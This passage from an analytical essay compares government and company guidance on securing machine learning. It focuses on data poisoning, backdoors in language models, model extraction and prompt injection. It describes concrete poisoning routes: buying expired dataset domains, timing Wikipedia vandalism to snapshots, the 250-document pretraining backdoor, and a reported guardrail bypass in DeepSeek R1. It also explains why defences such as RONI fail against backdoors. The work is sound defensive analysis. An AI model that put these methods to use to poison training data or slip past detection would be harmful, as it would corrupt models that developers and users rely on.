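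Google's *Controls* defines the remaining control, sanitisation, as "Detect and remove or remediate poisoned or sensitive data in training and evaluation." This states the goal fairly, but detection is the hard part, and the definition gives no method for it.

The pages are also inconsistent about consumers. According to one, only creators can reduce the risk of poisoning. On the other, Google also assigns four of the same controls to consumers that store models. This makes some sense, because a consumer can stop an intruder from changing its stored copy, though it can't remove bad examples from a dataset it has never seen.

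The entry on exfiltration fills the gap Microsoft had left on theft of the weights file. Google lists outside attackers, insiders, hijacked insider accounts and people who have a device with the model on it as threats. It adds that the file's size is not much of an obstacle to theft. An auditor could check the controls fairly easily by asking for a list of all copies and of everyone who can read them. But Google only says to "minimize" internal access, so a company with 500 people on that list could claim to comply.

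Google treats model extraction as a separate risk, "model reverse engineering", and assigns it to consumers alone because, on its map, queries reach the model through the application. The only control is managing access to the application, which in practice mostly means rate limits. This assignment is awkward for a company that trains a model and sells access to it. Such a company has the most to lose from a copy, but it has to think of itself as a consumer of its own model to find the relevant control.

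### From one answer to the advice

Google's *Risk Self Assessment* turns the map into 13 questions and produces a report on the risks that apply. One question is whether the organisation can "detect, remove, and remediate malicious or accidental changes" in its training, tuning or evaluation data.

The report on data poisoning compares the attack's effect to changing an application's logic. It then lists four controls that may help: training data sanitisation, secure-by-default tools, integrity management and access control. The company looks up the first and finds the definition quoted above, which advises it to detect and remove bad data, although it has just said that it can't.

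Google presents the tool as a way to start conversations, and it may well do that for a manager who has never thought about where training data comes from, but an engineer needs to look elsewhere. Google Cloud has a page for people who want to act on their report, but the text under "Data poisoning" is mostly about preventing unauthorised copying and access, and then offers consulting services.

The paper by Curry and Beanish gives the practical advice, matching every control with Google Cloud products. They write that poisoning "often appears as statistical anomalies" and recommend automated checks in Dataplex, a Google service for managing data. A check can raise an alert when the distribution of a value shifts or the number of empty fields jumps. These checks resemble the daily measurement that Microsoft recommended in 2019. Neither Microsoft nor Curry and Beanish suggest how large a shift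 should raise the alert.

Such a check could catch an attack like the dictionary attack on SpamBayes. In the earlier example, a word occurred in 1 of 5,000 spam messages before the attack and in 102 of 5,101 after 101 attack emails, so its share rose from 0.02% to 2%. A hundredfold increase across a whole dictionary of words would be easy to notice.

A backdoor is harder to detect. If a spammer hides an odd phrase in 2,000 of 10 million messages, those messages make up 0.02% of the data and barely change any overall statistic. A check for new phrases would find this one, but it would also flag every new product name and news event that week.

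### Amazon's five scopes

*Securing generative AI*, from Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), divides security responsibilities according to how the customer uses generative AI. The customer first identifies which of five numbered "scopes" describes its use. In higher-numbered scopes, it owns more of the system and has to provide more safeguards.

| Scope | What the organisation does | What it controls |
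|---|---|---|
| 1. Consumer app | Lets staff use a public chatbot | Its own data |
| 2. Enterprise app | Buys software with generative features under a business contract | Its own data |
| 3. Pre-trained model | Builds an application on another firm's model | Its data and the application |
| 4. Fine-tuned model | Trains another firm's model further | Also the fine-tuning data and the resulting model |
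| 5. Self-trained model | Trains a model from scratch | Everything |

A company that buys email software with a built-in generative assistant is in Scope 2. A company that builds its own spam filter is in Scope 4 if it fine-tunes another firm's language model and in Scope 5 if it trains the model itself. Ryland (2024) presented the matrix for Amazon at a NIST workshop. Amazon has since dropped "generative" from the matrix's name and added a second matrix for AI agents.

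In a later post in the series, AWS went through the mitigations in MITRE ATLAS and marked the scopes in which each applies. It marked cleaning training data only for Scopes 4 and 5. It marked no scope for two measures that Microsoft had recommended in 2019: making outputs less precise, for example by rounding confidence scores, and combining several models. AWS doesn't explain why, but it may have left the first blank because a chatbot normally returns text without a confidence score.

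The same post has some of the most usable advice in any of these documents on prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text that a model treats as instructions. AWS tells developers to assume that such an attack will succeed and to limit the damage with controls outside the model. In its example, a shop's chatbot looks up customers' orders. The application sends the logged-in customer's identity with every request, and the order system returns only that customer's orders. A customer who gets the chatbot to treat him as someone else still sees only his own orders.

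This puts a trust boundary between the model and the order system, and a developer could test it in a few minutes. In its launch post, Google had suggested adapting defences against SQL injection, an old attack that inserts database commands into a web form. AWS warns that firewalls designed for such attacks do not stop prompt injection, because the malicious text is ordinary language.

AWS points out that nobody can delete a single record from a fine-tuned model, so the customer has to remove the record from the data and fine-tune again. AWS was discussing privacy requests, but the same is true of a poisoned example. In both cases, the customer needs to have kept the fine-tuning data.

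### What a customer cannot check

Cloud companies describe this division as shared responsibility. Curry and Beanish split each control into "What we do" and "What you should consider", and say that customers get the first part without configuring anything. This often benefits small companies, since Google can afford better-guarded data centres than they can. But customers mostly have to trust that the provider does its part.

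AWS says that a buyer of an enterprise application "cannot directly implement controls" against the risks inside it, and should study the provider's design documents and ask for reports from independent auditors. AWS also suggests five questions for the provider. Three are about what happens to the customer's data and two are about intellectual property, but none covers how the provider keeps poisoned data out of its own training set.

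For Google's own models, Curry and Beanish describe extensive filtering to remove "harmful, biased, toxic, and sensitive information" and refer readers to a separate white paper for more detail. They don't mention poisoned data, though the control they are discussing covers it. A customer who never sees the training set can't measure how well the filtering works.

Customers who host a model themselves can also compare the file's hash with the one the provider published, and Google Cloud customers can turn on logs that show when Google staff access their data. A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the file since the provider released it, but it doesn't show whether the provider trained the model on poisoned data.

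Customers can also test how a model behaves, although such tests rarely reveal a backdoor. In a later control list for its cloud customers, Microsoft advises deploying only models that have passed a trusted verification process, and warns that unverified ones may contain backdoors or poisoned training data. Customers can enforce a list of approved models automatically, but someone still has to decide which models to approve, and no test reliably detects backdoors.

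Independent audits are the best available substitute. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends assessing model providers at least once a year and after significant changes, and checking that the assessors are qualified and independent. An auditor can see the provider's procedures and records, which the customer can't. But confirming that a provider filters its data doesn't show that the filter caught everything.

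Contracts give customers firmer commitments than guidance does, at least on privacy. Google's data processing terms require the company to handle customer data only as the agreement and the customer's instructions allow. But the self-assessment tool carries a notice that Google "disclaims any liability, loss, or risk" from its use. A company that follows the tool's advice and still suffers a poisoning attack should not expect compensation on that basis.

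### Guidance that also sells cloud services

All three publishers sell cloud computing, and critics could fairly object that their guidance also serves as advertising. Google's launch post illustrates the fourth element with three Google products. Chuvakin and Stone write in *SAIF in the real world* that Google Cloud is building security products around the framework's principles. Someone who completes the self-assessment can visit a page that links the same questions to Google's products and consultants. In Ryland's slides, the examples for each of Amazon's five scopes include an Amazon product.

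In AWS's table of mitigations, the advice under "Model Distribution Methods" for Scopes 3 to 5 is "Use models deployed in the cloud". This has a security benefit, since anyone who holds a device with a model on it can try to copy the weights. But a cloud company would recommend it in any case because it gives customers a reason to buy its services, and the table omits the drawback that customers then depend on the provider.

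Commercial interest may also affect which threats a company lists. Microsoft's 2019 list had separate entries for a provider that recovers its customer's training data and a provider that supplies a backdoored model. None of the 15 risks on Google's map is specifically about a provider that attacks its customer. The closest is "excessive data handling", which means keeping or sharing user data beyond what policy allows. Google has clearly considered the threat, though, because Curry and Beanish describe hardware encryption that hides data from cloud administrators.

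The main reply is that most of the controls are not tied to a particular product. None of Google's 24 control definitions names a product. Microsoft calls its 2021 guidance "product and vendor agnostic", and AWS organised its controls around a catalogue that an outside body maintains. A company can keep an inventory, check hashes and restrict access on any cloud or on its own servers.

This is a good defence of the control lists but a weaker one of the guidance as a whole, because the vendor-neutral parts tend to be vague. A company that uses another cloud learns from SAIF that it should detect poisoned data, while a Google Cloud customer also learns which service to open and what kind of rule to set. An engineer could apply the same rule in other software, but would have to find it in the manual for a product they don't use.

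Google's second reply is that it gave part of the framework away. In July 2024 it launched the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI). *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* (Adkins and Venables, 2024) lists Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and IBM among the other founders. OASIS Open, a non-profit standards consortium, hosts the coalition. Its first three working groups dealt with the software supply chain, the changing work of security staff, and governance, and a fourth, on AI agents, followed.

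In September 2025 Google donated SAIF data, including the risk map, to the coalition, according to OASIS Open's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025). CoSAI now maintains its own version. According to CoSAI, it has more than 45 partner organisations, publishes everything on GitHub, and lets anyone join the technical work for free. Google's competitors can therefore propose changes to the map, such as adding a threat that Google left out.

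The donation makes it harder for Google to favour its own products in the map, but it does less to counter interests that the members share. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all profit when customers move their models to the cloud, and several of the coalition's main sponsors, such as Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, sell security software. CoSAI is also no longer the only alliance of its kind. Nvidia, one of CoSAI's founders, started another in July 2026 (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*).

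## 2021 to 2024: the first government guidelines, set beside the company documents

Between December 2021 and January 2024, public bodies published four main texts on securing machine learning: a catalogue of controls from the EU, a set of principles from the UK, joint guidelines from 18 countries and a taxonomy of attacks from the US. Cybersecurity agencies don't sell cloud services, so their advice should be free of the commercial interests behind much of the company guidance. The four texts vary in specificity as much as the company documents do.

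### The EU agency's catalogue of controls

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* in 2021, the same month that Microsoft published its risk assessment framework. ENISA reviewed more than 200 documents, about a hundred of them on security, and consulted a working group. According to ENISA's *Artificial Intelligence*, the group included academics, industry experts, and officials from Europol and the European Defence Agency.

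ENISA arranged the results in linked tables, which sort 40 common algorithms by task, describe six main threats, list the weaknesses that let each threat succeed, and give 37 controls against those weaknesses. Under poisoning, for example, the tables list the weakness "No detection of poisoned samples in the training dataset", and a control for it is to remove suspicious examples from the training set. Only 16 of the 37 controls are specific to machine learning. The others are ordinary measures such as access rights and backups, for which ENISA drew on ISO 27001 and NIST's general catalogue of security controls.

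In an annex, ENISA suggests ways to carry out most of the controls. For cleaning data, it suggests Reject on Negative Impact, the defence that Nelson and colleagues tried on SpamBayes, or having a person check the most important examples. For checking a finished model, it suggests STRIP, in which the tester alters an input in many random ways and measures how much the model's answers vary. If the tester pastes sentences from other emails into an ordinary message, a spam filter should change its verdict some of the time. If the message contains a backdoor's trigger, the verdict stays "not spam" whatever else the tester adds, which reveals the backdoor.

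ENISA warns that STRIP may take too long on large datasets. STRIP also needs an input that contains the trigger, which a company is unlikely to have before launch, so it is more likely to help once the spammer has started using the backdoor.

Other entries give no method. Under one control, project teams should not reuse models from the internet without checking them, but the annex leaves blank the space for how to check them. But unlike Microsoft's lists, ENISA's catalogue has an entry for leaks of model weights, whether through human error or a badly secured contractor.

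### The UK principles

The UK's machine-learning principles date from 2022, when NCSC published *Principles for the security of machine learning*. The agency developed them by red-teaming a typical pipeline rather than a particular system. The document explains the reason for each principle, its goals and some ways to reach them. A machine-learning specialist told Tech Monitor that the principles pointed in the right direction but were "vague" on details.

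Parts of the 2024 revision are less vague. The NCSC advises organisations that can't vet their data labellers to split the dataset so that no labeller has access to all of it. It suggests showing ordinary users less detail than the engineers who maintain the model see. It also says that if a model keeps learning from its users, each retrained version should count as a new model, and a person should check it when one of its measurements has changed by a set amount.

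Like the companies, the NCSC doesn't suggest what that amount should be. It does give numbers for dataset size, such as 1,000 images per class for computer vision. These are rules of thumb for making a model work well, and data scientists had them long before anyone wrote security guidance. Nobody had comparable experience in telling a poisoned dataset from an unusual one.

In one principle, the NCSC warns that a company makes attacks easier if it reveals which open model it fine-tuned, because attackers can practise on that public model and then use what works against the company's version. This conflicts with the joint guidelines of 2023, which the NCSC led and which ask providers to embrace "radical transparency". The NCSC recognises the conflict and recommends that staff from several backgrounds review information before the company publishes it, but it does not say whether the company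 should name the model.

### The joint guidelines of November 2023

The NCSC and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* in November 2023. The other signatories were the US NSA and FBI, and agencies or ministries from Australia, Canada, Chile, the Czech Republic, Estonia, France, Germany, Israel, Italy, Japan, New Zealand, Nigeria, Norway, Poland, Singapore and South Korea. Security Magazine's *DHS CISA release joint guidelines for secure AI system development* described the guidelines as the first of their kind to be agreed globally, although neither China nor India signed.

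The companies that helped to develop the text included Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, IBM, Databricks, Palantir, Scale AI, Inflection and Imbue. RAND, CSET and other research centres also contributed. The agencies don't record what each contributor proposed.

The guidelines follow a system through four stages of its life.

| Part | Main subjects | One of its instructions |
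|---|---|---|
| Secure design | Staff awareness, threat modelling, choice of model | Scan and isolate models from third parties |
| Secure development | Supply chain, records of data and models, technical debt | Be able to restore data and models to a known good state |
| Secure deployment | Infrastructure, protecting the model, incident plans, release | Compute hashes or signatures of models and datasets as soon as training ends |
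| Secure operation and maintenance | Monitoring, updates, sharing lessons | Treat major updates as new versions |

Most of the advice describes an organisation that already follows it, as in "You know where your assets reside". A manager can check whether their own organisation matches the description. If it does not, the guidelines seldom explain what to do next, though they often refer the reader to a longer document.

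SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) called the guidelines "a curious collection of common sense suggestions". The criticism is fair for large parts of them. For instance, if a supplier can't meet an organisation's security standards, the guidelines tell the organisation to follow its own risk management policies, which it would have done anyway. They also tell organisations to treat an AI security risk as critical if a compromise could cause physical or reputational damage, a significant loss of business, a leak of confidential information or legal consequences. Almost any serious flaw meets one of these conditions, so Microsoft's severity ratings are more useful to a team that has time to fix only some of its flaws.

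The most distinctive part of the guidelines concerns responsibility. NCSC and CISA observe that users usually can't see enough of a system, or don't know enough about it, to judge its risks. Providers should therefore take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain. In practice, this means that a provider should:

- build in safeguards wherever possible and make the safest setting the default,
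- tell users about any risks it couldn't remove, and
- advise them on using the component securely.

Under the guidelines, a provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it "under its own name or trademark". A small company that builds a product on someone else's model is therefore both a user and a provider.

The cloud companies' control lists make each party responsible for securing what it controls. The joint guidelines also leave some of the work to the user, and ask providers to state which parts. But they put more of the burden on the provider, on the grounds that the customer often can't inspect what it buys. Amazon makes the same observation about buyers of enterprise software, but leaves them to investigate the provider.

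NCSC and CISA also want providers to supply audit logs and other security features "at no extra charge". Companies that sell security features are unlikely to have proposed this, so the contributors evidently didn't get everything they wanted. However, no provider has to comply. The agencies also exclude liability for any loss from using the guidelines, except where the law requires otherwise, much as Google does for its self-assessment tool.

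### NIST's taxonomy and the limits of defences

The NIST taxonomy is closer to a reference work. Vassilev and colleagues published the first edition in January 2024 to establish "a common language" on which later standards and practice guides could build. The March 2025 edition adds two authors, from the US and UK government institutes for AI safety and security. Finadium's *NIST finalizes guidelines for adversarial attacks on AI systems* reports that NIST also updated and restructured the part on generative AI.

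The taxonomy separates predictive systems, such as a spam filter, from generative ones, such as a chatbot. It classifies each attack by the stage at which it happens and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. The 2025 edition gives every attack a reference number, such as NISTAML.013 for data poisoning and NISTAML.031 for model extraction.

Vassilev and colleagues are most useful on defences, because they explain when each type fails. Cleaning the training data works less well against a small, careful attack than against one that controls a fairly large share of the data. Some methods try to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger from the model's behaviour, but they generally assume a fixed pattern, such as a patch in one corner of a picture. Another method trains a second model to recognise backdoored models, which requires first training thousands of example models. Vassilev and colleagues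 add that most of these defences were built for image classifiers, and that two methods of cleaning data failed against a backdoor in malware detectors.

A few defences, including Deep Partition Aggregation, come with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose the maker of a spam filter divides its training messages into 100 separate groups, using a rule that depends only on the message itself. It trains one small filter on each group, and the 100 filters vote on every incoming email. Each message that an attacker adds to the training data goes into only one group, so it can change at most one vote.

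Suppose an email gets 80 votes for "spam" and 20 for "not spam". To reach a tie, the attacker has to switch 30 votes, which takes at least 30 added messages. In general, if the winning answer leads by m votes, an attacker who adds fewer than m/2 messages cannot change the result, whatever the messages say.

The guarantee holds only for small attacks. Even a unanimous vote of 100 filters protects against only 49 added messages, and a spammer with a thousand accounts could add many times that number. Splitting the data into more groups would raise the limit, but each filter would then learn from less data and probably make more mistakes. If all the filters start from the same downloaded language model, the guarantee doesn't cover a backdoor in that model, because the backdoor could change every vote.

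The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues was meant to settle terminology, but it wrongly expands RONI, the abbreviation for Nelson's defence, as "Region of Non-Interest". Microsoft had used the correct name, Reject on Negative Impact, in 2019.

### One firm, four documents

A hypothetical software firm with 300 employees wants to sell a spam filter to other businesses. It downloads an open language model from a public sharing site and fine-tunes it on scraped web pages, including forums where people post scam emails. Customers' mail servers send messages to the finished filter, which returns the probability that each one is spam.

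The firm worries that somebody may have poisoned the web pages, that the downloaded model may be malicious, and that a competitor may copy the finished filter by querying it. The table shows what the firm would learn from the joint guidelines, the 2025 edition of the NIST taxonomy, Microsoft's 2019 threat model and Google's SAIF. "Actionable" means that an engineer could tell a month later whether the team had followed the advice.

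| Worry | Joint guidelines | NIST taxonomy | Microsoft, 2019 | SAIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned web pages | General: apply "appropriate checks and sanitisation" and record the data's sources | General: a choice of methods for cleaning data and training robustly, with their limits | Actionable: measure daily how the data varies and raise alerts | General: detect and remove poisoned data |
| Malicious downloaded model | Actionable: scan and isolate the file, and treat it as untrusted code | General: methods for finding and removing backdoors, mostly in image classifiers | General: use few outside models, and train sensitive ones in-house | General: keep an inventory and protect the integrity of stored models |
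| Copying through queries | General: detect and prevent attempts to extract confidential information | General: extraction is a defined attack on predictive models | Actionable: round the scores and answer only complete queries | General: manage access to the application |

None of the twelve entries is "absent", so by 2024 a firm that read any one of these documents would have known about all three dangers. But nine of the entries are too general to act on, and the three actionable ones are not equally useful.

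Microsoft's advice on poisoned data suits a daily feed, like the oil prices in its example. Our firm scrapes its pages once, so it has no earlier data to compare them with. It could scrape them again after a few weeks and examine those that had changed, but this wouldn't reveal any that were already poisoned on the first visit. The only guidance in the documents that the firm can use is Microsoft's review questions, which would at least prompt it to ask who can write to these forums.

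The UK principles would give the firm better advice on this point. The NCSC says to use untrusted data only as a last resort, because the techniques for finding poisoned examples have mainly been tested in academia. It suggests training on limited or synthetic data instead, though it admits that these have problems too. An engineer could follow this advice, but the firm would have to change its plan.

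NCSC and CISA give the most practical instruction on the downloaded model. The firm should scan the file and first open it on an isolated machine, because model files can hide malicious code. Marshall and colleagues had warned of poisoned models on sharing sites, but didn't mention code hidden in the file. Isolation doesn't protect against a backdoor in the weights, though. The file may open harmlessly and the filter may still let through every message containing a certain phrase.

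Training in-house, as Microsoft suggests, would avoid a backdoor that came with somebody else's model. But few firms of this size could afford to train a language model from scratch, and the scraped pages could still introduce a backdoor. The methods in the NIST taxonomy do examine the weights, but the firm would have to do original research to adapt most of them from images to text.

The joint guidelines can also help the firm detect a swapped model, provided that the model's maker has followed them. In an experiment that the NCSC cites, researchers altered a language model so that it gave false answers, then uploaded it to a public site disguised as another popular model. If the original maker publishes a hash of its file, as NCSC and CISA ask, the firm can discover such a swap by comparing that hash with the hash of the file it downloaded. But if the uploader is also the maker, the hashes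 will match whatever the model contains. The principle that providers should take responsibility also helps little in that case, since the provider may be an anonymous account.

Microsoft's advice on preventing model copying is the easiest to follow, since a company can round its model's scores with one line of code, but rounding hinders only some attacks. The UK's NCSC goes further in its principles, recommending that most users see only the model's decision and that detailed scores be reserved for authorised staff. ENISA recommends the same measure but warns that an attacker may get around it by sending more queries.

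The NCSC also suggests watching for users who send queries much faster than normal and slowing them down. This works better for a website with human visitors than for the firm, whose customers are mail servers. These may send thousands of messages in an ordinary hour, so a competitor with an account wouldn't stand out by speed alone.

The NIST taxonomy's index lists model extraction under predictive AI, which covers spam filters, but not under generative AI. If the firm later turned the same language model into an assistant that drafts replies, it would find nothing in the generative index about competitors copying the model.

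A firm that followed every actionable entry in the table still couldn't tell whether its pages or its downloaded model contained a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues write that strong defences against backdoors still require more research. The advice on backdoors is therefore general because nobody had a reliable method to recommend, and more detailed wording wouldn't have solved that.

### What the government texts did better

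Common definitions are the clearest achievement. Copying a model through its answers is "model stealing" in Microsoft's 2019 list and "model reverse engineering" on Google's risk map. ENISA puts it under "oracle" attacks, together with membership inference and model inversion. An engineer comparing these lists could easily think that one omits a threat it includes under another name. NIST's reference numbers avoid this problem.

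Government agencies were also more willing to say that defences fail. ENISA concludes that there is "no silver bullet" for attacks on machine learning, that nobody evaluates the defences in a standard way, and that the defences often reduce performance. The NCSC writes that complete security will never be possible. In its 2019 document, Microsoft acknowledged its lack of investment in some methods but listed Reject on Negative Impact and several research defences against altered inputs without mentioning their weaknesses.

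This candour affects what firms do. A firm that knows data cleaning often misses small attacks won't treat a clean result as proof of clean data. It may decide to keep old versions of its model, or to make sure that a customer's mail isn't deleted because of a single wrong verdict. If a firm has read only "detect and remove", it may think it has dealt with the problem once it has bought a tool.

An agency can be candid more easily than a company, though. The NCSC doesn't lose customers by admitting that a defence is imperfect, and it doesn't have to keep a filter running. Companies have to choose a defence and use it, and their best guidance describes such choices. The joint guidelines have no equally concrete version of Bursztein's advice to compare each new filter with the previous one on the same traffic.

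The government texts also have fewer ties to products. NCSC and CISA recommend two testing tools from Microsoft and one from IBM, but list them alongside tools from the universities of Toronto and Virginia and from a Singaporean agency. All the tools are open source, and the agencies state that a link is not an endorsement. None of the four texts recommends moving models to a cloud service. The NCSC asks readers to weigh the savings from a rented or pre-trained model against the danger of attacks designed for it.

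### Who borrowed from whom

Government guidance drew openly on company work. In 2022 the NCSC told newcomers to start with Microsoft's *Failure Modes* and MITRE ATLAS, the catalogue that grew out of Microsoft's work with MITRE. By 2024 the NCSC had added NIST's taxonomy and a guide from Germany's cybersecurity agency to the list. It also pointed to Google's AI red team as a model for large organisations, and to Google's instructions for people who label data.

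The joint guidelines have a heading on technical debt (engineering shortcuts that save time now and cause trouble later) and cite a paper by Google researchers for it. For model extraction, they cite the same experiments by Tramèr and colleagues that Microsoft had used in 2019. Their citations of government sources are less careful. The reading list includes NIST's abandoned 2019 draft, which a new draft had replaced eight months earlier, and describes it with a sentence that belongs to the ISO standard two entries above.

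Borrowing in the other direction is harder to trace. Microsoft and ENISA both applied ISO 27001 to the machine-learning pipeline in December 2021, so similarities between their controls may only reflect the shared standard. Amazon arranged its mitigations by MITRE ATLAS, which is not a government publication. The most direct link is that Cisco helped write NIST's taxonomy. The joint guidelines most clearly influenced another government document, the *Code of practice for the cyber security of AI*, which the UK's technology ministry, DSIT, says builds on them.

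## 2023 to 2026: what experiments on data poisoning did to the advice

By early 2024, companies and governments were telling developers to find and remove poisoned data. Microsoft's 2019 list still gave the most specific instructions. It rated targeted poisoning Critical and suggested anomaly sensors, data sanitisation and Reject on Negative Impact (RONI). All three rely on assumptions about the attacker, and experiments have shown that an attacker can get around them with little effort.

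### What the 2019 defences assume

An anomaly sensor compares today's training data with yesterday's and raises an alert if a statistic, such as the share of messages that users mark "not spam", jumps. This works only if the attacker adds enough data to move the statistic, and adds it quickly. A spammer who adds a little more poisoned data each week also shifts the baseline, so the change may not trigger an alert.

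Sanitisation discards individual examples that don't resemble the rest. It assumes that poisoned examples stand out, as Marshall and colleagues did when they wrote that poisoning "injects outlying training samples". An attacker can avoid this by starting from genuine examples. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018), researchers took harmless Android apps and gave each one ten features, such as permissions, from a malicious app that they wanted a detector to miss. They sent the altered apps to VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus programs on a file. Of the 11,847 altered apps whose originals had passed as harmless, 10,536 (89%) still passed. A company that relied on VirusTotal for its labels would have trained on them as harmless apps.

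RONI ignores what an example looks like and measures what it does. To test a message Q, Nelson and colleagues drew 20 training messages (T) and 50 test messages at random. They trained one small filter on T and another on T plus Q, and compared their mistakes on the test messages:

impact(Q) = errors after training on T + Q − errors after training on T

They repeated this five times, averaged the results, and rejected Q if it did substantial harm. They kept the training sets tiny so that a single message could have a visible effect. RONI caught every dictionary attack email and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each attack email reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, and each ordinary spam message reduced it by at most 4.4.

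A backdoor passes this test easily. Suppose a spammer gets a message containing only the words "cobalt heron" into the training data, marked "not spam". SpamBayes scores each word separately, so the message lowers the scores of "cobalt" and "heron" and leaves the others practically unchanged. If neither word occurs in the 50 test messages, the filter classifies them the same way with or without the new message, so the measured impact is zero and RONI accepts the message. Testing a thousand such messages together wouldn't help, because the test set still wouldn't contain the trigger.

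Nelson and colleagues had reported a related failure in 2008. RONI could not tell the malicious contractor's emails from ordinary ones, because they affect a message that has yet to arrive. Microsoft still listed RONI under targeted poisoning, even though its inventors had said it misses that kind of attack.

*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* describes a variant that measures each example's effect on one chosen message. The defender has to know which message the attacker is targeting, so the variant is mainly useful for investigating an attack that somebody has already noticed. The amount of computation is another obstacle. Nelson's procedure trains ten small filters for every message it checks, which is feasible for SpamBayes, but nobody could retrain a large language model for every document.

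### Buying a place in the training data

In 2019, most research assumed that attackers had a reliable way to tamper with large datasets, so there was still room for doubt. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways to do it. Most of the team worked at Google or Google DeepMind.

The first attack exploits the way many image datasets are distributed. Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, the publisher releases only a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures, sometimes years later. By then some of the domains have expired, and anyone can buy one and put different pictures at the old addresses.

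Carlini and colleagues examined ten datasets of this kind. An attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 408 million images, by buying expired domains for $60 a year. The researchers bought some of these domains, served only error messages from them, and counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned.

They also tested whether so few images would matter. They trained a model on a copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025%, and left the captions unchanged. In 60% of attempts, the model misclassified a picture chosen by the attacker in the way the attacker intended. Attacks meant to get a harmless picture flagged as indecent worked more than 90% of the time.

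Their other attack relies on timing. Wikipedia forbids crawling of the live site, so developers train on official snapshots, which a program makes twice a month. The program goes through the articles in a fixed order, so an attacker can usually predict to within half an hour when it will reach a given article, and vandalise the article just before. A volunteer may undo the edit minutes later, but it stays in the snapshot. By a cautious estimate, an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles, though Wikipedia's edit limits and bans would lower that figure. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves and found no sign that anyone had used the domain attack.

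These attacks led to unusually concrete advice. Dataset publishers can list a hash for every image, so that downloaders can reject any that have changed. Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply volunteers' corrections before releasing it, which would raise the share of bad edits caught from roughly 50% to 90%. An engineer could easily check whether either measure is in place.

However, checking images against their hashes discards a lot of usable data. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites often resize and re-encode images, so a strict check would throw out 62% of the surviving images to keep out a few bad ones. Six datasets added hashes after the researchers contacted their publishers. Three datasets that came out after the paper's first release did not include hashes,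 and no one could have required them to.

Neither measure helps if a page was already poisoned when someone first collected it. The firm in the previous section that scraped forums for scam emails had the same problem.

### The 250-document experiment

In October 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues) reported that the poisoned percentage of the training data hardly matters. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic. Researchers used to describe poisoning as a percentage, which implied that large models are hard to poison because they train on so much text.

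They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models, including every model of the two largest sizes, received about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, a common rule of thumb. The other half, which came only from the two smallest sizes, received either half or twice as many. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens.

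With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The share of the largest model's training data follows from the average length of a poisoned document:

250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 poisoned tokens

13 billion parameters × 20 tokens = 260 billion tokens in total

420,000 / 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

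That is fewer than two tokens in a million. Earlier work had assumed that attackers control 0.1% of the data, which for this model would be about 155,000 such documents.

The backdoor only made the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. It didn't make the model leak data or write insecure code, and without the trigger the model behaved normally. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it in a raw model, before the further training that turns it into an assistant. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive that training, and they describe earlier findings on the question as inconclusive. In a side experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as they continued training the model on clean text.

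The researchers' fine-tuning experiments came closer to producing a dangerous backdoor. They trained Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its public service. An attacker would need to get poisoned examples into the fine-tuning data, which is usually harder than posting them on the public web.

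Later research has planted backdoors during pretraining in somewhat larger models. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* studies backdoors that make a model switch languages, in models of up to 24 billion parameters. It examines how triggers work inside a model, so it doesn't show whether 250 documents would still be enough at that size. The number could plausibly stay roughly constant for frontier models too, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

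Data poisoning has been reported at least once outside the laboratory. According to Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories in 2025. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on the text, and users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails.

### What is left of the 2019 advice

If a few hundred documents are enough to poison a model, daily statistics are of little use against a careful attacker, because 0.00016% of the data won't noticeably change any overall figure. Voting schemes such as Deep Partition Aggregation, described in the previous section, also become impractical. A developer would need more than 500 separately trained models to guarantee a result against 250 poisoned documents, even if all the models agreed. Each would learn from about half a billion of the 260 billion tokens.

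Filtering holds up somewhat better. Banerjee and Aarne consider a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text. The attacker then has to plant 1,000 times as much for the same amount to get through, or 250,000 documents instead of 250. For a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens, they put this at 0.00029% of the data and conclude that even extraordinarily accurate filters let enough poison through. (They assume shorter documents than Souly and colleagues report, which makes little difference.)

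This calculation seems too pessimistic in one way, since planting 250,000 documents takes far more work than planting 250 and gives investigators more to find. But it may also be too optimistic, because it treats each document's detection as a matter of chance, and an attacker who finds one style of writing that gets past the filter can use it for all 250.

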